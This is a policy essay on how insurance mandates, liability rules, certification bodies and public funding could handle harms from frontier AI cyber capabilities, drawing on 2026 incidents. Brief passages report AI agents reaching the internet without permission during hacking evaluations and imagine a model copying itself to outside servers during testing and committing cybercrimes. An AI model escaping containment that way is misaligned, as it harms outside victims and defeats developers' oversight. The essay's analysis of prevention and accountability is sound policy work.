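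Policies would last a year and cover the developer's whole business instead of individual models. Weil compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer bases the premium on an estimate of the employer's payroll and corrects it at the end of the year. A large change would require an immediate reassessment. His examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), and abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

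Because the insurer would have to pay for any accident, it would keep monitoring during the year and could refuse further cover until problems were fixed. If OpenAI's policy had required it to report any agent that reached the internet without permission, the insurer would have learned of the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. It could then have insisted on an explanation before the hacking evaluations continued, though it might have misunderstood the signs, as OpenAI did.

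The mandate would have to control what insurers can exclude. Trout is confident that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters that worry people most. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American want to go further and have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

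The policy's terms could matter just as much. Many policies cap what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue. All four of Anthropic's incidents arose in one contractor's exercises, so an insurer might treat them as one error and apply a single limit to all four, while the victims would count four errors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over how to define an "AI incident" and how much cover to require for incidents of different severity.

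Timing could cause similar trouble. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made during its term or an agreed extension. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August. If Anthropic had changed insurers in June, each insurer might have said that the other should pay. An occurrence-based policy, which covers anything that happens during its term, would avoid this, but insurers dislike such policies because claims can arrive decades later.

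A fully insured developer may also take less care. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts only after the developer has used up its own assets. A developer with $5 billion would then pay the full cost of a $1 billion accident, which would give it a strong reason to prevent one. But victims might have to wait while a court worked out what the developer owned.

The hardest practical problem is that insurers may be unwilling to sell enough cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few specialists to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of perhaps 6–10% of that amount. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He doesn't want AI development to stop because developers can't get insurance, so he proposes two remedies.

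Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. If developers refused, the government would threaten to make insurers join a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. The pool would charge developers more than a mutual would and probably do less to prevent accidents. The American nuclear industry uses both kinds of arrangement.

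### Harm during internal tests

A mandate limited to products on sale would miss much of what went wrong in 2026. Trout's mandate would also cover internal evaluations. One of his examples of a catastrophic accident is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Weil's policies would cover all of a developer's operations, including its tests, and he expects insurers to reward better containment during evaluations.

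Trout's version of mandatory insurance would have done little for Hugging Face or Anthropic's victims, because he counts an accident as catastrophic only if it causes more than about $100 million in losses. That threshold hardly matters when the developer is OpenAI, which can pay for Hugging Face's repairs itself, but it would matter to a hospital that lost $50 million because of a developer with little money.

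Insurance also pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised the suggestion that insurance without liability could make companies bear the cost of their risks. A clinic that can't recover its lost referrals from the developer can't recover them from the developer's insurer either. A mandate would therefore not help the many businesses whose only loss is financial, unless courts or legislators also widened the duty of care.

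Victims may also go unpaid if the developer ignored a warning. Insurers sometimes refuse to pay when the policyholder was grossly negligent or broke the policy's terms, and OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking evaluations might have given an insurer an excuse to do so. The mandate should make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer, as many compulsory motor insurance laws do.

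Weil's list of changes that require a new assessment includes new abilities, but a developer may discover these by running the very test that goes wrong. The list therefore needs an addition: the law could also require developers to get the insurer's approval of the containment before any hacking test with the safeguards off.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares a poorly designed mandate with a better one:

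| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can write many | No exclusions for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
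| Permitted insurers | Almost any, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but no subsidiary that insures only its parent |
| Likely sellers | Several competing insurers | A single mutual or pool |

He expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. With only $100 million at risk on each policy, an insurer entering a new market would rather sell first and learn from the claims than pay for an expensive study of the danger. Insurers competing for customers might charge too little. They would also hesitate to invest in making a developer safer, because a rival could then offer that developer a cheaper policy.

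The richest companies would avoid outside scrutiny altogether. Many large corporations own a captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. Google's captive would have no reason to distrust Google's judgment about its own models. For the same reason, Trout wouldn't let a developer meet the requirement by holding enough money in reserve. In Ramakrishnan's example, a large enough reserve would improve the developer's choice as much as insurance would, but nobody outside the company would inspect anything.

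The narrow mandate puts so much money at risk on so few customers that the insurer would have to study how a catastrophe might happen before it set a price, rather than wait for claims. If it were the only insurer in the market, it would also keep most of the benefit of its safety research. Trout prefers a mutual because it returns any surplus to its members, and because those members could lend it engineers who understand the models, few of whom work outside the developers.

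A mutual with four or five members might not be much more independent than a captive, because the developers would own it and each would want low premiums. If five members shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $400 million, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating, so members who pushed premiums too low would endanger its right to sell the cover. Each member would also have a reason to complain about a careless rival, since it would share the cost of that rival's losses. Those protections are useful, but the government should probably appoint some of the directors as well.

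Trout judges both designs by how much harm they prevent. Someone mainly concerned with paying victims would rate the broad mandate higher, because it would cover many accidents that the narrow one leaves out. He argues that small accidents need less attention, since existing insurance covers most of them and companies that harm their own customers lose business. The second reason doesn't apply to Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the evaluation.

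### Making the developer alone liable

Trout thinks insurance works best if the law channels liability for catastrophes to the developer. Victims could then claim only from the developer and its insurer, not from the contractor, the cloud host or the business that used the model. Nuclear law treats power plant operators similarly.

He argues in part that making only one company liable for an accident should lower the total premium, because insurers have a limited amount of cover to offer. If five companies might be liable for the same accident, each needs a policy, and insurers have to divide that cover between them. With one liable company, they can put all of it behind a single policy.

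Channelling would also protect the insurer. An insurer that inspects a developer's test environment and overlooks an open connection could face a lawsuit for careless advice. Some insurers avoid offering safety services for this reason, and they might offer them if the law directed every claim to the developer.

Trout would ideally also make the developer strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. A liability insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by helping its customers win in court, for example by advising them not to keep records that might look bad later. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, so prevention becomes the better investment.

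Negligence creates a further problem when one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge a company by what its competitors do. If the insurer paid for a better way to isolate hacking tests and one developer adopted it, victims could argue that the others were negligent for not having it, and the same insurer would have to pay. The insurer would therefore have less reason to help the best developer improve than to help the worst one catch up. Trout admits that this is partly theoretical, since an insurer facing very large losses might want higher standards anyway.

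The main objection to channelling is that it would let careless contractors escape liability. If a model got out of one of Irregular's exercises through an open connection and caused a catastrophe, the victims couldn't sue Irregular. But they would lose little, because a contractor of that size couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. The developer, knowing it had to pay for its contractor's mistakes, could choose and supervise the contractor accordingly. It would still be sensible to let the insurer recover something from a reckless contractor, because a developer can't see everything a contractor does.

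### Bills and official proposals

Mandatory insurance for frontier developers seems to have attracted more support from academics than from legislators so far. The California working group that Weil and Arnold were advising named insurance as a possible policy tool in its 2025 draft report, but the group was advisory.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill includes much of the liability system that Trout wants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, and the institute's summary defines these as:

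- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- a significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Businesses that deploy models, cloud companies and users would be exempt, and a frontier developer couldn't use a contract to make others reimburse it.

The bill's summary lists no duty to insure among its key provisions. Under strict liability without insurance, a developer like the one in Ramakrishnan's example would buy only the cheapest measures. The bill partly compensates by letting victims collect the whole loss from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, which helps if at least one of those developers can afford to pay it.

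The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Weil thinks Congress could amend it to require insurance, since the bill already provides for licensed verifiers and federal supervision.

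Senators have shown more interest in liability since the incidents. On September 30, members of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for victims to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Proposals like these could make a later insurance mandate more useful by giving insurers more liability to cover.

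Weil says that some AI companies already buy insurance for their agents and that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements. He doesn't name them, and a developer could welcome government requirements in general while opposing mandatory insurance.

### Cost, small developers and politics

At 6–10% of the amount covered, a $2 billion policy would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year. Trout estimated that rate for smaller policies, so the true cost could be higher. The top of the range is about 1.5% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. Weil argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums in proportion to its risks. If a premium makes a developer slow down or change direction, he thinks the system has worked.

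That is right only if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer charging 6–10% of the cover each year is pricing as if it expected to pay out the full amount once every 10 to 17 years. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has a 1% risk with basic measures, which would justify a premium of $20 million on $2 billion of cover, but it might have to pay six to ten times as much because the insurer is unsure of the risk. A developer can reduce some of that surcharge by being more open, but not the part that reflects how little anyone knows about the technology. A mutual insurer would help because it could return the money to its members if the feared losses never came.

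The cost could ruin smaller developers. Cohere's annualised revenue in mid-2025 was about $100 million, less than the lowest of these premiums. Trout would apply his mandate only to the few frontier companies, and says that if it did reach smaller ones, the required cover could grow with their activities. He also argues that forbidding captives protects smaller competitors, because insurers might not create a market for anyone else if the richest companies could insure themselves.

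The judgment-proof argument is about companies like a small developer with a dangerous model, which has the least to lose and would gain the most from an outside inspection. A mandate that exempted small companies would leave out the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example, whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do. A start-up would have to find an insurer or a richer partner only if its models could cause a catastrophe. That would still keep some newcomers out of the frontier, which would harm competition.

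Weil is hopeful about the politics of requiring AI developers to show that they can pay for the harm they might do. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already face this requirement, so he thinks legislators would find it familiar.

Recent experience is less encouraging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. In California, for example, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made companies liable for harm, and a year later signed SB 53, which doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

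In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a measure weaker than compulsory insurance. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that even this was unlikely to become law, because President Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* also expected no early progress on the competing bills in Congress.

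A state might be a more realistic place to start, since American states regulate most insurance and a joint underwriting association needs approval from state regulators. But a single state would struggle to create a market for $2 billion policies, and Reuters reports that part of the Senate package would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If Congress passed that part without an insurance requirement, it could block a state mandate.

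## The case for private certification with limits on liability

Under an insurance mandate, the insurer both inspects a developer and pays for its accidents. A rival proposal separates the two jobs. Government sets safety goals for frontier models and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet them. The developer chooses an IVO and pays its fee. In some versions, a developer that passes also gets a safe harbour, or legal protection if someone later sues it.

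Weil, who opposes the proposal, describes where it came from. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters think that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. The approach doesn't require a safe harbour, because a law that compels developers to take part, as in Hadfield's version, doesn't have to reward them for it.

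### What a certificate could be worth in court

Suppose an IVO had certified the developer in the earlier example a month before a criminal got past its model's filter and a hospital patient died.

If certification brings full immunity, the family loses, even if it can prove that the developer's staff knew the filter often failed.

A presumption of reasonable care is weaker. The court assumes the developer was careful until the family proves otherwise. But a negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption matters mainly if the law requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if the family was relying on an inference such as Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The presumption wouldn't help a developer facing strict liability.

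With no protection, the certificate is only evidence. The jury may find it impressive, or may learn that the IVO never tested the filter.

These differences affect what the developer does beforehand. Suppose an extra monitor costs $3 million and would spare outsiders $20 million in expected damage, but the IVO doesn't require it. All the figures are invented, and they ignore any effect of the monitor on the verdict:

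| Effect of the certificate | Chance that victims win | Liability the monitor saves | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | $12 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 10% | $2 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | Nothing | No |

Weil makes this complaint about safe harbours in general. A developer that had reason to take any worthwhile precaution now has reason to take only those that earn the certificate. If the IVO required the monitor, the developer would buy it to keep its protection, so the result depends on how demanding the IVO is.

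### Certainty, speed and a reason to take part

Certification lets a developer find out what counts as reasonable care before it runs a test or releases a model, whereas under a negligence rule it finds out from a jury after an accident. This helps most with questions that juries judge poorly, such as whether Anthropic should have run the hacking exercise it never tried, because an IVO could publish a list of the exercises it expects. The public also benefits, because someone checks whether the developer's precautions are reasonable before anyone is hurt.

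An IVO could also change its requirements faster than a legislature or agency could. Within weeks of the July 2026 disclosures, it could have required its clients to prove that their hacking tests were isolated and their tasks solvable. California has given its agency until January 2028 just to decide how IVOs will qualify.

Supporters can also argue that a safe harbour gives developers a reason to accept outside assessments. A developer that volunteers for an assessment risks creating a record that a victim's lawyer will later use against it, so it may want some protection from liability in return.

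This last argument has become weaker. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Illinois's SB 315 makes large frontier developers hire outside auditors every year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Its description of the Illinois measure mentions no protection from lawsuits in return. Anthropic has also called for compulsory independent evaluation. If the largest developers will accept compulsory audits without such protection, the public has little reason to give up its right to sue them. A safe harbour might still attract smaller companies that aren't legally required to take part.

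### What California signed

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, passed without a shield from tort liability. Weil gave a conflicting account on July 29, 2026, writing that the bill would have let developers earn such a shield and that it had failed that session.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version of the bill in which certification created a legal presumption that might protect developers in civil cases. The provisions listed in the Assembly committee's July 1 analysis no longer included a presumption. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. At most, this guarantees that the jury hears about the audit. Failing to follow a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

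Hiring an IVO is voluntary under the law, which takes effect on January 1. The legislature dropped an earlier plan for a state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

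A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial interest would impair their independence. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. The digest mentions no new right for victims to sue.

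### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, on May 27, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Weil writes that the law sets up a pilot lasting several years, in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve no more than five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would strengthen a company's defence in court but wouldn't give it full immunity. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a voluntary safe harbour under the same department that gives participants a presumption, but it refers to companies that use AI rather than develop it. If this is the same scheme, Connecticut has chosen the middle option. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

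The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make certification compulsory for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still in committee in September. Each developer would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report to both the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The IVO would assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from released models, so it should look at how the developer contains its hacking tests.

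The bill contains no safe harbour for developers. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them in areas such as outside audits, but it would preserve general laws that don't single out AI developers. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably survive. California's voluntary scheme probably would too, but Illinois's compulsory audits are at greater risk.

### Would developers choose lenient certifiers?

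Weil's main objection is that an IVO depends on repeat business from the companies it judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them and could shop around for a favourable rating. Competition pushed the agencies towards leniency, and Weil expects it to push IVOs the same way.

The market for certifying frontier developers could be even more vulnerable, because it would have so few customers. An IVO with four clients of similar size would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left over a harsh report. SB 813 lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses but forbids tying the fee to the result. That stops a company from paying for a pass, but the IVO may still worry about losing next year's contract.

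Supporters often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers now pay for the testing. Weil replies that the laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. He thinks it earned its authority in the decades when it answered to these insurers, who paid for its mistakes. But the insurers' money may not have been the reason. The laboratory may simply have been good at testing, and it kept its reputation after manufacturers started paying.

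He explains the later success by saying that buyers want a serious test because they are usually the people an appliance might injure. The explanation isn't perfect, because an electrical fire can spread to the neighbours, but the buyer still has a strong reason to avoid one. An OpenAI customer has much less reason to care whether OpenAI's hacking tests might damage Hugging Face.

Weil's better example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought. This supports his case for letting AI developers' insurers handle verification.

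### Licensing and revocation

According to Weil, defenders of private certification reply that government would license the IVOs and revoke the licence of any that graded too easily. He answers that an agency would need enough technical expertise to second-guess the IVOs and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If government had both, there would be much less reason to use private certifiers.

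This is partly right, but the FRONTIER Act shows how an agency could manage with less expertise than direct regulation requires. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. Judging a certifier after a failure is easier than judging a model beforehand. The department could also order another assessment to check the first.

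Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might collect fees for years before anything exposed its leniency. Near misses could expose it sooner if the department treated them as evidence of failure. The department would also need some expertise of its own, because the bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and someone has to estimate both. If only two or three IVOs had licences, officials might hesitate to revoke one that several developers relied on.

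Changing who chooses and pays the IVO would address Weil's objection more directly. Anthropic's proposed framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The government could also assign an IVO to each developer, which would stop developers from shopping around. Both changes would remove much of an IVO's reason to be lenient, though neither would make it pay for its mistakes.

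### When the certifier missed the danger too

Suppose a model can disable hospital equipment, but the developer's evaluations don't test for this and the IVO doesn't notice the gap. The developer releases the model, and patients die.

In California, their families could sue the developer for negligence, and SB 813 would not stop them. The developer would point out that outside experts hadn't thought of the exercise either. A jury might well accept this, since the families' complaint is that a reasonable tester would have thought of it. This defense would be much weaker if the developer had found the danger itself and hadn't told the IVO.

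The families might then sue the IVO. SB 813 gives it no immunity, so their claim would depend on general law, and two older California cases suggest different outcomes. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that an accounting firm owed no general duty of care to investors who had relied on its audit of a computer company.

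The patients' case is weaker than the shoe buyer's because they did not rely on a certificate. But they suffered physical injury, whereas the investors lost only money and could have protected themselves by contract. A court could reasonably let the patients' claim proceed. Ramakrishnan's argument for holding commercial testing firms liable for serious failures would also support their claim.

The FRONTIER Act would largely close off such claims after a catastrophe, which it defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Claimants could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A power company that lost $2 billion of equipment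 could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied in its report. The bill forbids such lies but sets no fine for them, so the main sanction is loss of the licence.

The immunity appears not to cover smaller accidents, so an IVO might be liable for one death but not for a hundred. A legislator might want this immunity to attract auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the present supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent", and few firms would enter the business if one overlooked exercise could bring a billion-dollar claim. But the groups also asked for a system in which auditors face legal consequences for negligence, so the federal bill protects certifiers more than they wanted.

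A compromise would be to let victims sue a careless IVO for up to the amount of insurance the law required it to carry. As long as the developer remains liable, this limit would cost victims little, because the developer has far more money than any IVO. The IVO would still lose something when it was wrong, which is what Weil finds missing from the proposal. If a legislature protected both the developer and the IVO, the patients' families would have nobody to sue, however careless both had been.

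## The case for public support for defenders, and who should fund it

Suppose a criminal downloads a free AI model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a small hospital's computers. No American insurer or IVO examined the model. The hospital has nobody to sue, because the criminal can't be found and the model came from a foreign company with no American assets. Cases like this are the main reason to fund defenders as well as hold developers accountable, because a well-defended hospital loses less no matter who built the model.

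Such cases may become common. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that restricting access to a powerful hacking model only delays the threat, because other companies soon catch up. They point to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and modify. Early research suggests it may match the leading American models at cybersecurity. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate from past trends in *Beyond Glasswing* that downloadable models lag the best ones by about eight months.

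Attackers are also getting faster. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Attackers can use a patch, or software repair, to find the flaw it fixes, so anyone slow to install it is in more danger once it comes out.

### Why markets underprovide defence

Much essential software is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change its code, and volunteers often maintain it. For example, wolfSSL is open-source cryptography code that other programs build on, and it is found in billions of devices. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let criminals run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

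Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough check of such a library costs $1 million and saves each of the 20,000 companies that use it $500 in expected losses. The check is worth $10 million in total, but no company will spend $1 million to save $500, and each would rather let others pay. Economists call such a check a public good because everyone can benefit from it at once and it is hard to exclude those who didn't contribute.

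A criminal who exploits a software flaw keeps whatever he makes from it, while a defender who fixes it gets only part of the benefit. In *Operation Patchlight*, a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Brundage uses this contrast to explain why open-source security gets too little money. Big technology companies pay for some of it because they rely on open-source libraries, but they have little reason to spend more than they save themselves.

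The small hospital has a different problem. It gets much of the benefit of protecting its network, but others bear some of the loss if an attack succeeds. Suppose better security would cost $300,000 a year and prevent $200,000 in expected losses to the hospital and $400,000 to its patients and neighbouring hospitals. The spending is worth twice what it costs, but the hospital would be $100,000 a year worse off. Lawsuits by patients could make the hospital bear more of these losses. But a small hospital may be judgment-proof, and a neighbouring hospital that loses only money probably can't recover it.

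Even a hospital that wants better security may struggle to buy it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that security companies have little reason to design products for such a small and fragmented group of customers. Hospitals also compete with banks for specialists. Many managed with weak security because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attacks could remove that protection.

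Hospitals were struggling to secure their systems before the current models existed. Brundage cites figures showing that American hospitals took an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment, and that 17% said ransomware had led to serious patient harm. In *Who Pays?*, Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-enabled attacks, partly because they can't afford the computing or the staff to use the best models for defence.

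### What support consists of

Most proposals start with giving defenders early or cheap access to strong models. The ordinary safeguards on these models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the July attack. Developers now lift some restrictions for defenders whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak service, which about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using by September.

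A small organisation may not need access to the model itself. Surnow suggests that a developer or trusted third party could scan the organisation's network and pass on the results. Anthropic has moved in this direction, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Enterprise customers can have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings, but they cannot give it other tasks.

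Defenders also need money for staff. Brundage would pay people to identify the most important libraries, check flaws and patches by hand, and contact maintainers. Many volunteer projects have nobody to do this work.

Shared information about threats helps defenders decide what to fix first. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported on November 13. Yet of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 appeared on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A hospital with one IT administrator can't install every fix, but it can start with the flaws on this list. However, CISA adds a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it.

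Utilities often need direct help because they run old equipment they can't switch off for repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside operators and having national laboratories test new tools on digital copies of control systems. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, already funds similar work for hospitals. Its UPGRADE programme is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and repair flaws, and one of its teams is building digital copies of hospitals for testing.

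### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon's general strategy, which they call "differential access", is to shape who can use advanced AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. It requires developers to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers and get useful tools to defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon think developers have concentrated on keeping attackers out and lack a plan for the defenders who need the most help.

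Restricting access to a model gives society time to prepare before attackers have a similar one. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if someone uses the time to make and distribute a vaccine. They concede that restrictions delay useful products, make developers' claims hard to check and divide organisations into those with access and those without.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is an example of this division. The project gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can find flaws in their own software. Surnow writes that only about 50 organisations had access for the first two months, and that most of the roughly 200 in the expanded group were multinational companies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the 12 named partners as mainly American technology companies and banks. It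 suggests that countries without access should share threat information and negotiate with the developers as a bloc.

Starting with large software companies makes sense because one patch to a popular operating system protects millions of users. But a hospital still has to install the patch, and some of its equipment may run software that no Glasswing partner makes. Ee and Kraprayoon would therefore also give priority to services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water, energy and transport.

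### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. It wrote that the main constraint was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Partners usually repair their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't count those repairs, but they can count some of the repairs to open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself.

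Claude first identifies a possible flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate. An outside security company then tries to reproduce it and reports it to the maintainer if it is real, although Anthropic sends some reports without this check. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, and users have to install it. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved Anthropic's May count of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures:

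| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers aren't keeping up with reported flaws. The share with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. The backlog includes some false alarms and some flaws too minor to fix, since 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check.

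VulnCheck's critique, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 added since early September, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which it knows the maintainer has released a fix. Anthropic's total is probably the better measure, although Anthropic is reporting on its own work. VulnCheck also has an interest, since it sells data about software flaws.

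The critics' complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and hadn't yet judged the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings are valid, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside companies reviewed, and it counts real flaws that maintainers decide aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also says some maintainers asked it to slow down.

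Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code and have paid engineers. Anthropic says its customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. These are self-reported results from favourable cases, but they suggest that money for engineers and reviewers would do more good than another large scan.

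Leaving the backlog alone is risky because someone else may find the same flaws. VulnCheck warned in September that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix it first. It had counted two duplicates among Anthropic's findings that month, and has since counted more than 1,600. A criminal who found a flaw first would exploit it.

A patch only works once someone installs it. Linux developers released a fix for a serious flaw in mid-October, but two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (November 6, 2026). Their customers then had to test and install the fix. Surnow writes that the time between a flaw being published and attackers using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. By comparison, the hospitals' 491 days looks far too slow, though most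 flaws never reach CISA's list.

Installing patches faster has its own risks. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish testing them. Some businesses may find this worthwhile, but a hospital has to worry that an untested patch will disable its equipment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

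### What the proposals and programmes would pay for

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), wants Congress to create a one-time programme of matching credits for work with frontier models. Kertai and Castro proposed it in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos.

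Brundage's Operation Patchlight would spend much more, at $2.4 billion. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to open-source security and $1 billion to grants for companies and non-profits that build tools for infrastructure operators. He also wants developers to provide AI services worth at least $1 billion a year for five years.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that Congress fund open-source projects, smaller businesses and utilities, and that private companies contribute money, tools and expertise.

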